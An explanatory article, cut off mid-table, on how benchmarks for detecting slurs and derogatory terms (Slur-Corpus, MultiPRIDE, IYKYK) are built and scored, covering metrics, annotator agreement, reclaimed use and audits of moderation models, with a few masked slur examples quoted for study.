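# Benchmarks for derogatory-term detection: how they are built, what they measure, and their limits for cultural and historical language

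## What a derogatory-term benchmark contains and how it gives a score

Derogatory-term detection is the use of software to find words and phrases that demean a person or a group. Social media companies use it to decide which posts to remove or pass to a human moderator. Museums and archives use it to find catalogue entries whose wording they may want to change or explain, and it can help historians trace hostile language through old newspapers and books. Researchers compare detection systems on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of texts that people have labelled, with a rule for scoring how well a system's output matches those labels.

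A derogatory term is a word or phrase that, in a given use, demeans a person or group. A slur is a derogatory term aimed at a social group, such as an ethnic, religious or sexual minority. Hate speech is an attack on people because of a group characteristic, whether or not it includes a slur, and using a slur doesn't necessarily make a text hate speech. Museums and archives use a wider category, the contentious term, for any word that may be inappropriate or sensitive today, whether or not its author meant to insult.

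### A word and its uses

Software that detects derogatory terms has to find a word, work out its sense, and then judge whether the writer used it to demean people. For example, a search for "race" in an old newspaper may return both a report of a rowing race and an editorial on "inferior races". Only the editorial uses the word for a supposed human category. That sense is not always derogatory, since a law against discrimination also uses "race" for a human category without demeaning anyone.

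Museum staff meet the same problem in their catalogues. *Defining an Ontology for Museum Critical Cataloguing Terminology Guidelines* (Canning, 2024) turns the in-house language guide of London's Victoria and Albert Museum into structured data. The guide treats its terms as potentially rather than inherently problematic. For each use of a term, Canning records where and when people used it, for what purpose, and about whom. The guide gives 328 suggestions for handling its 73 terms, because the right action for an object's historical title may be wrong for a label the museum wrote recently.

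A slur is not conclusive evidence that a post is derogatory, because people also write slurs to object to them. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn et al., 2024) includes a post, with the slur masked, that tells straight creators to "stop putting the word [SLUR] in your edgy show/movie". Philosophers of language call this mentioning a word, as opposed to using it. Mention is common in counter-speech (replies that challenge hateful posts), and online it often appears without quotation marks.

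Members of a targeted group may also use a slur about themselves to express solidarity or pride, which is called reclaimed use. Kurrek, Saleem and Ruths (2022), in *Enriching Abusive Language Detection with Community Context*, give the example "Tr\*nny here, some of us are actually really cool", from Reddit. They found the same word in a forum for Honda owners, where it was short for "transmission".

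### Three kinds of detector

The simplest detector is a word list, or lexicon. The software flags every text that contains a listed term, and anyone can see why. *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017) measured how accurate this method is, using about 25,000 tweets that contained terms from Hatebase, a public lexicon of hate speech. Paid workers sorted the tweets, and a majority called only 5% of them hate speech. The share would be higher for derogatory terms in general, because the workers had a separate category for tweets that were offensive but not hateful.

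Word lists also miss hostile texts that contain no listed word. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) describes a set of tweets collected without filtering by hate words. For every 100 hateful tweets with a known hate word, the set had 14.6 without one, so a list of those words would have missed about one in eight hateful tweets.

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples. It can use context that a word list ignores, but it also learns incidental patterns in the examples. Kurrek and colleagues cite a collection of Wikipedia discussion comments in which 58% of the comments containing "gay" were labelled toxic, compared with 10% of all comments. A classifier trained on such data is liable to flag "she makes me happy to be gay" as toxic.

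Their own experiment used almost 40,000 Reddit comments, all containing a slur. They trained BERT, a language model often adapted for classification, and it labelled 89% of the comments correctly. But it also flagged 47% of the reclaimed uses as derogatory. These errors barely lower the overall accuracy because only 553 of the comments were reclaimed uses. When the researchers added the forum's name to each comment, the share of reclaimed uses flagged as derogatory fell to 40%, so some of the evidence the model had lacked was outside the comment's text.

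A prompted language model needs no labelled examples for the task. The user writes an instruction, perhaps with a definition of hate speech, and the model returns a label and often a reason. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) reports that platforms are turning to this method as Perspective API, a widely used service that scored comments for toxicity, shuts down.

Earlier models had trouble with quoted hate. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 labelled 9% of the counter-speech in its tests as hate speech. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports that Llama 3 misclassified 94% of the counter-speech sentences in *HateCheck* (2020), a benchmark of written test sentences.

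Newer models do much better overall. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) ran four of them on *HateCheck* in September 2026, and all four scored above 0.95 out of 1. One, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, still flagged 27 of the 173 sentences that quote hate speech in order to challenge it, even though it acknowledged the quotation in its written reasons. Another, Hy4 Preview, missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than otherwise identical sentences about other groups. Results for one model do not carry over to another, since different language models often give the same text different labels, as *xList-Hate* (2026) notes in its survey of earlier work.

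### The parts of a benchmark

The study by Davidson and colleagues shows most of the parts of a benchmark in the order researchers usually assemble them. The team started with a term list, the Hatebase lexicon, searched Twitter for the listed terms, and drew a random sample from the results. Their labelling instructions told annotators that a particular word, however offensive, did not by itself make a tweet hate speech. Three or more paid crowd workers labelled each tweet, and a majority vote decided the final label. The team dropped tweets without a majority, which left 24,802.

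The vote produces the reference label, which the benchmark treats as correct. The remaining part is the scoring rule, which compares a detector's output with the reference labels.

*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a benchmark of reclaimed slurs, instructs annotators to judge from their own lived experience and not to treat "derogatory" and "offensive" as synonyms. It publishes every annotator's answer without marking any single label as correct, so anyone who wants to compute an ordinary score must first choose a voting rule.

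How researchers select texts for a benchmark strongly affects prevalence, the share of texts that are derogatory or hateful. If they label only tweets that contain strong hate words, prevalence in the benchmark rises, so it isn't a reliable estimate of how much hate speech is on the platform. Prevalence also affects scores, since a detector with high precision on a benchmark rich in hate speech will have much lower precision where hate speech is rare.

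### From counts to a score

Most detectors give each text a number, and the user picks a threshold above which the detector flags the text. The table shows how an imaginary detector performs at four thresholds on an invented benchmark of 200 texts, 40 of them derogatory according to the reference labels (a prevalence of 20%).

| Threshold | Derogatory, flagged | Harmless, flagged | Derogatory, missed | Harmless, not flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
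|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 16 | 4 | 24 | 156 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 140 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 38 | 114 | 2 | 46 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 40 | 160 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

Precision is the share of flagged texts that are derogatory. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags 50 texts, of which 30 are derogatory, so precision is 30/50, or 0.60. Recall is the share of derogatory texts that the detector flags, here 30/40, or 0.75. At a lower threshold, the detector flags more derogatory texts but also more harmless ones, so recall rises and precision usually falls.

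F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. At a threshold of 0.1, for example, their ordinary average is 0.60, but F1 is 0.40.

Average precision does away with the choice of threshold. It is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold moves. Using only the four rows of the table, one takes each gain in recall and multiplies it by the precision at that point:

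0.40 × 0.80 + 0.35 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.25 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.59

A real calculation uses every distinct score as a threshold. A detector that ranked the texts at random would get an average precision of about 0.20, the prevalence, so 0.59 is well above chance. *HateDay* (2024), a study of hate speech on Twitter, notes that very different patterns of precision and recall can produce the same average precision. Two detectors with the same score could therefore suit different users, such as a moderator who wants few false alarms and an archivist who wants to miss nothing.

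Researchers also report related measures, such as accuracy, which is the share of all texts that the detector labels correctly. Here that is 170 of 200, or 0.85, at the 0.5 threshold. Accuracy can be misleadingly high when one label is common, and software that never flagged anything would score 0.80 here. Balanced accuracy, which Wang and Song used, avoids this by averaging the share of derogatory texts flagged (0.75) and the share of harmless texts not flagged (0.875), which gives 0.81. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the detector flags, here 20 of 160, or 12.5%. It is the only one of these error measures available for the public version of *SLAyiNG* (2025), a collection of queer slang, because its makers labelled every example harmless.

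F1 also depends on which label is the target. In the table, the target is "derogatory". If it were "harmless", F1 at the same threshold would be 0.90. The average of the two F1 scores, known as macro F1, is 0.78. "F1" may therefore refer to different measures in different papers.

A detector's F1 can rise without the detector getting better at distinguishing reclaimed from derogatory uses. Chance and Chang tested this with ShieldGemma, a Google moderation model, by adding an instruction that reclaimed language breaks no rule. With "reclaimed" as the target label, F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but the model's violation scores fell for derogatory posts as well as reclaimed ones. Raising the threshold on a detector that flags too many posts has a similar effect, and it risks missing real abuse.

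### How far the annotators agree

All these scores depend on the reference labels being correct. Researchers check the labels by having several people judge the same texts and measuring how often they agree. The raw percentage of agreement is misleading when one label is rare.

Suppose two annotators read the same 100 posts and each marks 5 as derogatory, but they have only one marked post in common. They agree on that post and on the 91 that neither marked, so their raw agreement is 92%, even though they agree on only one of the nine posts that at least one of them marked.

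Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce. Two people who each marked 5 posts in 100 at random would both say "derogatory" with probability 0.05 × 0.05 and both say "harmless" with probability 0.95 × 0.95. Together that makes 0.905. Kappa divides the agreement achieved beyond chance by the most that was possible:

kappa = (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.16

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would give, and negative values are worse than chance.

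Kappa compares two sets of labels. Krippendorff's alpha does the same job for any number of annotators, and it copes with texts that some of them skipped. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it through disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

In the example, the annotators disagree on 8% of posts. Of their 200 pooled labels, 10 are "derogatory", so the expected disagreement is about 9.5% and alpha is again 0.16.

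These measures also depend on how common the label is. If each annotator had marked half of the posts as derogatory, the same raw agreement of 92% would have given a kappa of 0.84. A low value can therefore come from a rare label, vague instructions or a real difference of opinion about the words, and the value alone is not enough to tell which. Looking directly at agreement on the rare label helps. Davidson and colleagues had an agreement score of 92% from the company that supplied their workers, but while a majority of workers called a tweet hate speech in 5% of cases, they were unanimous in only 1.3%. For roughly three in four of the tweets labelled hate speech, at least one worker had chosen a different label.

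Kappa can also measure a detector's agreement with the reference labels. Chance and Chang used it to test eight language-model systems and Perspective API on the 300 posts of *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*. Annotators labeled about 59% of those posts as reclaimed by majority vote, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have an accuracy of 0.59. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model beat that, and only with definitions in the prompt. Kappa between the systems and the majority of community annotators ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. These results show that an accuracy above one half can reflect almost no agreement beyond chance, but the models tested mostly date from 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to current models.

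Before relying on a score from any of these benchmarks, a reader needs to know what its makers counted as derogatory, how they selected the texts, and who labelled them. A detector can lose points merely for applying a wider or narrower definition. If the makers gathered texts with a word list, the score doesn't reflect how a detector handles texts the list missed. A crowd worker, a museum cataloguer and a member of the group that a slur targets may each label the same sentence differently.

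## Slur-Corpus and MultiPRIDE: labelling what a slur is used for

Slur-Corpus consists of 39,811 Reddit comments, the same ones on which BERT flagged 47% of the reclaimed uses as derogatory. Every comment contains a slur, so a detector has to classify what the writer used the word for rather than just detect it. Each comment has one of four labels.

Kurrek, Saleem and Ruths (2020), in *Towards a Comprehensive Taxonomy and Large-Scale Annotated Corpus for Online Slur Usage*, built Slur-Corpus to address a known fault in earlier corpora. Most researchers collect abusive text by searching for keywords, and classifiers trained on that text tend to treat the keyword itself as abuse and so flag victims who repeat what someone called them.

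### Choosing comments by forum

The team searched Reddit comments from October 2007 to September 2019 for three slurs and their plurals. One slur targets gay men, one Black people and one transgender people. The search returned 2.6 million comments. A random sample of these would have shown how often each use of a slur occurs on Reddit, but the team expected it to miss the less common ones, such as reclaimed use and counter-speech.

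Kurrek and colleagues therefore chose comments by forum. Reddit consists of thousands of forums, each with its own subject, rules and moderators. They looked for forums that supported each targeted group, forums that were hostile to it, and general ones such as "funny" and "politics". They classified each forum by its name, rules, description and moderation, and by how its users voted on comments containing the slur. They also removed bots, dropped the longest quarter and the shortest quarter of the comments, and kept at most five comments per author.

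Just over half of the resulting comments are derogatory. The share is about 59% for the slurs against gay and transgender people and 38% for the slur against Black people. These figures depend on the mix of forums, so they can't be used to estimate how Reddit users in general use the words.

Saleem (2021), in *Abusive Language Through the Lens of Online Communities*, collected 100 comments for each of nine slurs from each of three platforms to measure how much the source matters. The share of derogatory comments was 98% on two notoriously hostile 4chan boards, 67% in a random sample from Twitter and 60% in one from Reddit. A single annotator labelled all 2,700 comments, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between 4chan and the other two is too large for that to explain.

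### The four labels and the people who applied them

The scheme follows an account of slurs by the philosopher Christopher Hom, to which the team added homonyms.

| Label | What the writer does | Comments | Share of corpus | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derogatory | Conveys contempt for a person or group | 20,531 | 51.6% | 9% |
| Non-derogatory, non-appropriative | Quotes, discusses, recalls or objects to the slur, or uses it sarcastically | 16,729 | 42.0% | 35% |
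| Homonym | Uses another meaning of the word, such as "transmission" | 1,998 | 5.0% | 32% |
| Appropriative | Reclaims the slur as a member of the targeted group | 553 | 1.4% | 68% |

Some of the labelling rules are debatable. A comment with several slurs generally takes the label of the most derogatory use. Self-deprecation counts as derogatory, so if a gay man writes that he looks like a [slur] in a photo, his comment gets the same label as a comment from someone who insults him with the word. If he means it proudly, the label is appropriative, but a short comment often gives too little evidence to tell which he meant.

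The team chose 20 annotators from 412 applicants, aiming for a mix of sexualities, ethnicities and genders. Training took two days and included two rounds of 200 practice comments, each followed by a discussion of the reasons for the labels. The team then paired annotators who were as demographically different as possible. When a pair disagreed, the authors decided the label.

The pairs agreed on 78.6% of comments, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.60. Agreement was much worse on reclaimed uses. The authors had to settle 68% of the comments finally labelled as reclaimed, so both annotators had independently chosen that label for only about 177 of the 553. A detector's score on reclaimed uses in this corpus therefore largely measures its agreement with the authors' judgement.

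Annotators also labelled comments without seeing the surrounding conversation. To test the effect, the authors rechecked 100 comments labelled derogatory from a forum where transgender people parody discussions of transgender issues. After reading the thread and the writer's history, they changed 44 of the labels. A parody forum is close to a worst case, so the error rate for the whole corpus is probably much lower.

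### What classifiers scored, and what the forum's name added

In their 2022 experiment, Kurrek and colleagues reduced the four labels to two, derogatory and everything else. They compared Perspective API with two classifiers they trained on the corpus: BERT and logistic regression, a simpler method that weighs the words and short phrases in a comment. They classified each comment with a model that had not been trained on it.

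| Detector | Accuracy | Derogatory, flagged | Quoted, discussed or opposed, flagged | Reclaimed, flagged | Homonyms, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 0.61 | 71% | 53% | 53% | 11% |
| Logistic regression | 0.80 | 83% | 22% | 61% | 17% |
| BERT | 0.89 | 88% | 10% | 47% | 6% |
| BERT with forum name | 0.89 | 88% | 9% | 40% | 5% |

Perspective API was not trained on these comments, which partly explains its low accuracy. Its errors included flagging more than half of the comments in which people discussed a slur or objected to it. In a smaller test in 2020, one comment telling someone that a word was a slur received a toxicity score of 0.953 out of 1.

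Training on the corpus helped most with comments that quote or discuss a slur, and much less with reclaimed use. Logistic regression flagged a larger share of reclaimed comments than Perspective API did. A classifier has little to learn from because the corpus contains only 553 examples of reclaimed use.

The forum's name helped less than the drop from 47% to 40% might suggest, since that drop amounts to about 42 comments. Across the whole corpus, adding the name corrected 1,364 of BERT's errors and introduced 1,067 new ones, a net gain of 297 comments in almost 40,000. Nearly all of the gain came from false alarms, which fell by 285, while missed derogatory comments fell by only 12. Adding the names of five similar forums brought no further improvement. Logistic regression had an accuracy of 0.80 with or without the forum's name.

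A model given the forum's name can also learn to rely on it too much. Saleem found that many of the new misses came from supportive forums, where the model stopped flagging comments that annotators had labelled derogatory. An expert with access to the context then reviewed 50 comments labelled derogatory that the model had missed, and judged 30 of them not derogatory. The expert changed the label on only 6 of 50 derogatory comments that the model had caught.

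So some of the model's apparent failures are probably errors in the reference labels. But this evidence comes from one expert and a small sample, and the expert had the same kind of information as the model. If both treat comments in a supportive forum as well-meant by default, they will agree even on a comment that was hostile.

### One sentence under three schemes

In an invented example, someone teases a straight friend by writing, "Don't be such a [slur], it's only a spider," using a slur for gay men. A detector flags the comment.

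| Scheme | Likely reference label | The detector's flag is |
|---|---|---|
| Slur-Corpus | Derogatory | Correct |
| Hateful, offensive or neutral | Offensive | Correct if "offensive" counts as a target label, otherwise a false alarm |
| Hate speech, yes or no | No | A false alarm |

Under Slur-Corpus's scheme, the comment is derogatory because the insult only works if being gay is contemptible, and the annotation guide gives an almost identical example. With three labels like those in *HateDay*, many annotators would choose "offensive", since the writer is crude but isn't attacking gay men. A yes/no scheme might define hate speech as abuse that targets a protected group, or people for belonging to one. The friend isn't gay, so an annotator who applied that rule literally would answer "no".

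A detector trained on Slur-Corpus could therefore look oversensitive on a hate speech benchmark even though it is working as trained. Conversely, a detector that does not flag the spider comment would lose recall on Slur-Corpus but might still suit a platform that bans only hate speech.

### Prescriptive and descriptive guidelines

Another annotator could apply the same rule to the last row of the table and answer "yes" instead of "no", reasoning that the insult demeans gay men in general. How often annotators disagree in this way depends on their instructions.

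*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of annotation guidelines. Prescriptive guidelines state one rule, which annotators apply whatever they personally think. Descriptive guidelines ask annotators for their own view. Both are legitimate, but the labels they produce measure different things.

The researchers tested the difference on 200 tweets from the collection by Davidson and colleagues, choosing only tweets on which the original annotators had split two to one. They recruited 60 people in Britain and randomly assigned them to three groups of 20. The first group said whether they personally felt each tweet was hateful. The second used detailed guidelines to judge whether each tweet met the criteria for hate speech. The third answered the second group's question using only the short yes/no rule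 applied to the spider comment above.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own opinion | 74% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 94% | 0.78 |
| Short rule only | 73% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two annotators. The short rule produced no more agreement than asking for opinions, and the two groups disagreed about much the same tweets. People who get only a one-sentence definition seem to fall back on their own views, and many benchmarks provide little more. Röttger and colleagues place the guidelines of Davidson and colleagues in neither category, because the guidelines combine a brief definition with criteria that call for personal judgement, such as the writer's intent.

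Prescriptive labels let researchers measure how often a detector departs from a stated policy, which is why *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) recommends them for content moderation. When annotators disagree, either someone misapplied the rule or the rule didn't cover the case, and the error or gap should be fixed. High agreement doesn't show that the rule is good, because annotators can apply a bad rule consistently.

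Descriptive labels can be used to measure what share of people find a post hateful, whether one group sees it differently from another, and how many people would accept a detector's decision. Low agreement between annotators is not a defect here, though it is hard to distinguish real differences of view from carelessness. The main difficulty is that representing a population's views of a single post takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators. One study that Röttger and colleagues cite collected ratings from 641 people, but for only 15 texts. Taking a majority vote also discards the range of views that the labels were supposed to record.

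Slur-Corpus is mostly prescriptive. Its annotators learned a common scheme and discussed their differences in training, and the authors settled the remaining disagreements. The team also made a less prescriptive choice by deliberately mismatching the annotator pairs to get a range of opinions, but most of that range was lost when the authors chose the final label.

### MultiPRIDE

MultiPRIDE is a newer benchmark with a narrower focus. It tests whether systems can tell if a writer is reclaiming the term. Nineteen teams took part in it as a shared task at EVALITA 2026, an evaluation campaign for Italian language technology. In a shared task, the organisers give every team the same labelled training texts and rank their systems on a test set whose labels they hold back.

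In *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026*, Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues (2026) assembled 4,983 posts from 2020 to 2022. The Italian and Spanish posts are tweets, and the English ones come from Twitter and Reddit. They selected the posts with two keyword searches. The first used terms from a multilingual lexicon of hurtful words, which they extended after consulting LGBTQ+ people. The list included slurs but also ordinary words such as "gay" and "trans". The second kept only posts that also contained words such as "pride", "rainbow" and "rights", or their Italian and Spanish equivalents, because reclaimed use seemed more likely in those posts.

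Five native speakers from a pool of 165 labelled each post. The organisers tried to balance the pool by gender and LGBTQ+ identity. Annotators answered whether they thought the terms were "used in a reclaimed way", and the majority answer became the label. In the terms of Röttger and colleagues, the question is descriptive, but the majority vote then removes the differences of opinion.

Teams trained their systems on 60% of the posts, and the organisers tested the systems on the other 40%. The organisers also trained a BERT-type model as the baseline in each language. They ranked systems by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels.

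| | Italian | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 1,811 | 1,461 | 1,711 |
| Reclaimed | 346 (19%) | 221 (15%) | 147 (9%) |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Baseline, macro F1 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Best system, macro F1 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Best system, F1 for "reclaimed" | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.35 |

Macro F1 makes the English results look better than they are. A program that always answered "not reclaimed" would score about 0.48, and two submitted runs scored lower. The winning English system combined Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small language model from Anthropic, with a database of reclaimed terms. It found 22 of the 59 test posts that annotators had labelled as reclaimed, but also gave that label to 45 others.

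The labels are part of the problem. An alpha of 0.16 is close to chance agreement, although a rare label always lowers alpha. The organisers give one English post as an example of reclaimed use in which the writer says they use a slur for transgender people only when talking about car transmissions, and adds that transgender people are too fabulous for an abbreviation. There is no sign that the writer belongs to the targeted group. In Slur-Corpus, this post would be labelled as a homonym or a discussion of the word.

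Italian is easier partly because some individual words predict the label. In the test set, "forcio", an altered spelling of an Italian slur for gay men, and its plural appear only in reclaimed posts. The word "trans" appears in 451 posts labelled "not reclaimed" and 5 labelled "reclaimed", so a system could classify most of the "not reclaimed" posts correctly by detecting that word. *MilaNLP at MultiPRIDE* (Crescenzi, Muti and Nozza, 2026) reports strong results from logistic regression on words and strings of letters, which fits this explanation.

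The "trans" posts point to a more basic limit of MultiPRIDE, whose "not reclaimed" label covers insults, news, neutral descriptions and complaints about insults. A high score is therefore not evidence that a system can tell a reclaimed slur from a hostile one, so a moderator would need to test that separately.

In a second version of the task, for Italian and Spanish, systems could also read the short biography on the author's profile. The best macro F1 was 0.90 in Italian and 0.74 in Spanish. The biographies mostly didn't help, although the organisers had expected them to because reclaimed use depends on who is speaking. Of the 24 systems they could compare with and without biographies, including their own baselines, 15 scored lower with them, and the largest gain was about 0.03. Several teams blamed the biographies, many of which contain only something like "Music lover" or "Madrid".

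Biographies also raise a privacy problem that forum names mostly avoid. In *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026) trained a model to estimate from posts and biographies whether an author was LGBTQ+. They warn against using it to identify or expose anyone. A moderation service that relied on such estimates would have to make one for every user it checked.

These results are a poor guide to what the best systems could do now. Only four teams built their systems around generative language models, and the single proprietary model among them was a small one from 2025.

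### What a search for known slurs leaves out

A word list containing the three slurs and their plurals would flag every comment in Slur-Corpus, because the team used those words to collect the comments. Its recall would be perfect, and its precision would equal the share of derogatory comments, 0.52. The resulting F1 of 0.68 looks respectable, even though a word list can't distinguish one use of a slur from another.

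Neither benchmark can show whether a detector would recognise a derogatory term that the benchmark's makers didn't search for, such as a new coinage, a disguised spelling or a slur against another group. "Forcio" is in MultiPRIDE because it was on the list of search terms, and a term gets on the list only if someone compiling it knows the term. Results for one slur also don't apply to another. In Saleem's sample, almost half of the comments containing one antisemitic slur used it as a homonym, because the word is also a Spanish nickname and a common misspelling of "like".

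Slur-Corpus has no examples of hate without slurs, and MultiPRIDE has no label for it. *Towards Ethics by Design in Online Abusive Content Detection* (2020) notes that abuse expressed through sarcasm, stereotypes or ambiguous wording is harder to recognise than explicit insults, even for human annotators, who may need background knowledge to understand it. Such abuse is also rare in many existing datasets.

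The effect on recall can be large. BERT detected 88% of the derogatory comments in Slur-Corpus. Suppose it detected the same share of hateful posts that contain a known hate word and none of those that don't. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* reports 14.6 hateful posts without such a word for every 100 with one. At that ratio, BERT would detect 88 of every 114.6 hateful posts, a recall of 77%.

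## IYKYK: members of the targeted groups judge reclaimed slurs

IYKYK (internet shorthand for "if you know, you know"), a corpus from April 2026, relies only on members of the targeted groups to judge whether a slur is reclaimed. MultiPRIDE's annotators also included people from outside the group. Even IYKYK's annotators often disagreed with each other, which makes the corpus a useful test of how far a reference label can be trusted.

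### The posts and the annotators

The corpus has 300 English posts, 100 each for the f-word (used against gay men), the n-word (used against Black people) and the b-word (used against women). The team collected about 12,000 posts from Twitter and added texts from three older datasets. They then scored the texts with Detoxify, an automatic toxicity classifier, and chose the 300 posts from those it rated either highly toxic or not toxic as identity attacks.

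This leaves out the posts that the classifier was unsure about, which probably include many of the interesting ones. It also tends to exaggerate how well similar classifiers match human judgement, because clear-cut scores are easier to match. The sources also differ by slur. Twitter supplied 66 of the f-word posts but only 28 of the b-word posts. Most of the other b-word posts come from DynaHate, a dataset of texts that people wrote to fool a hate speech classifier. Any difference between slurs may therefore be partly due to their sources.

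The team recruited annotators through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, three networks for under-represented groups in AI research. Of the 54 people who filled in the screening form, 21 completed the task: six for the f-word, six for the n-word and nine for the b-word. Each labelled 100 posts for a $45 gift card. They received written definitions but no training, because the team assumed that people in the field already understood the importance of careful annotation. The team also interviewed seven of the annotators.

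The annotators worked in AI, so they are not a representative sample of Black people, women or LGBTQ+ people, and *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* does not claim that they are. Their similar education and jobs might make them agree with each other more than a broader sample would, but they came from several countries, and some spoke English as a second language.

### Seven questions and little agreement

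Annotators answered seven questions about each post. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for each.

| Question | F-word | B-word | N-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppose the author is in-group. What kind of reclamation is this, if any? | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Is the use derogatory? (No assumption about the author) | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Whom is the slur directed at? | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| What is the main context? | 0.13 | 0.22 | −0.03 |
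| What is the second context? (Optional) | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.07 |
| Should a moderation model report it if the author is in-group? | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Should a moderation model report it if the author is out-group? | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |
| Published average | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.06 |

"In-group" means belonging to the group that has reclaimed the slur. The possible answers to the first question were "pride", "insular" and "neither". "Pride" reclamation treats the slur as an acceptable name for the group, as many people now do with "queer". "Insular" reclamation expresses camaraderie between members, but the word remains unacceptable as a general name for them. The contexts included quotation, counter-speech, sarcasm and discussion of the slur.

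The optional question lowers the averages, but without it they would still be only about 0.17, 0.24 and 0.09. Agreement on reclamation was low even when the team merged pride and insular use into a single "reclaimed" answer, so the distinction between the two is not the main cause. Alpha for the merged answer was 0.10 for the f-word, 0.21 for the b-word and −0.03 for the n-word.

Annotators agreed about the n-word no more often than chance would predict. They chose one of the two "reclaimed" answers 73% of the time for that slur. If six people answered at random with that probability, all six would agree on about 15% of posts. With the merged label, all six annotators agreed on between 11% and 13% of posts for each slur.

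Some of the disagreement came from missing context. One post used the b-word for women and joked that they "want a lemonade moment". One reader took this as a reference to Beyoncé, whose 2016 album is called *Lemonade*, and another thought it was nonsense. Other disagreements were about the words themselves. A trans interviewee did not reclaim the f-word because they saw it as belonging to cisgender gay men. An interviewee who annotated the n-word said the "-er" form signals malice more strongly than the "-a" form.

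But some of it was probably confusion. The corpus has no homonym label like Slur-Corpus's, although some f-word posts are about cigarettes and at least one b-word post is about a dog. Annotators left nearly 12% of the required b-word answers blank, partly because some did not want to judge posts that also contained slurs against groups they didn't belong to.

The results show that members of a group can disagree about its slurs. They don't show whether members agree more than outsiders would, because no outsiders labelled the same posts. MultiPRIDE's mixed pool of annotators had an alpha of 0.16 on English posts, but this can't settle the comparison because they labelled different posts and answered a different question.

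### Who wrote the post

The last two questions ask for a decision about the same text and differ only in the supposed author. The table shows how often annotators wanted a moderation model to report a post. It also shows the average gap between Perspective API's "identity attack" score and the share of annotators who wanted the post reported.

| | Would report, in-group author | Would report, out-group author | Perspective's distance, in-group author | Perspective's distance, out-group author |
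|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-word | 29% | 56% | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| B-word | 41% | 56% | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| N-word | 24% | 54% | 0.42 | 0.14 |

To find what else influenced these decisions, the team trained a model made of many decision trees and counted how often the trees split on each feature. The trees split most often on the writer's supposed group. Two other prominent features were whether the annotator found the use derogatory and whether the writer aimed the slur at themselves. These counts don't show the direction or size of a feature's effect. The setup also favored the writer's supposed group, because the team entered every annotation twice and changed only that feature.

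The team also analyzed when the supposed author changed an annotator's decision. For all three slurs, such changes were more likely when the annotator saw pride reclamation. For the n-word, they were 56 percentage points more likely when a post quoted the slur than when it discussed identity. Quotation counts as non-derogatory in Slur-Corpus whoever quotes the slur, so the same post could have different labels in the two benchmarks. The team does not consider these results statistically significant because there are only 100 posts for each slur.

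For the n-word, Perspective's scores were much closer to what annotators wanted for an outsider's post. The team concludes that Perspective is calibrated as if the author were not Black. But a program that gave every n-word post a score of 0.54, the average share of annotators who would report an outsider's post, would produce the same pattern. Its average distance from what annotators wanted would be at least 0.30 for in-group authors. For outsiders it would be about 0.16 if annotators answered at random, and their alpha of −0.06 suggests that their answers were close to random.

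So Perspective may give the word a high score regardless of context, since it scored none of these posts below 0.40. That would still be bad for Black users who use the word among themselves. It also scored some ordinary uses of other words too high. "Smoking 20 f\*gs at once is insanity" received a score 0.70 higher than the share of annotators who wanted it reported.

### The audit of moderation models

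In November 2026, Chance and Chang, who had both worked on the corpus, used IYKYK to audit possible replacements for Perspective API. They tested four moderation models, each alongside a general-purpose model from the same family, and included Perspective for comparison. The general-purpose models answered "reclaimed" or "derogatory" directly. Most of the moderation systems give other kinds of output, so the researchers had to convert it to those two labels.

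| Moderation system | General-purpose counterpart | Output the audit counted as "derogatory" |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-Moderation (OpenAI) | GPT-4o | The answer "derogatory" |
| LlamaGuard 3 (Meta) | Llama 3.1 8B | Any "unsafe" verdict |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | Gemma 2 9B | A policy violation score above 0.5 |
| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | WildLlama 7B | A "harmful request" verdict |
| Perspective API | None | An identity attack score above the 0.7 threshold |

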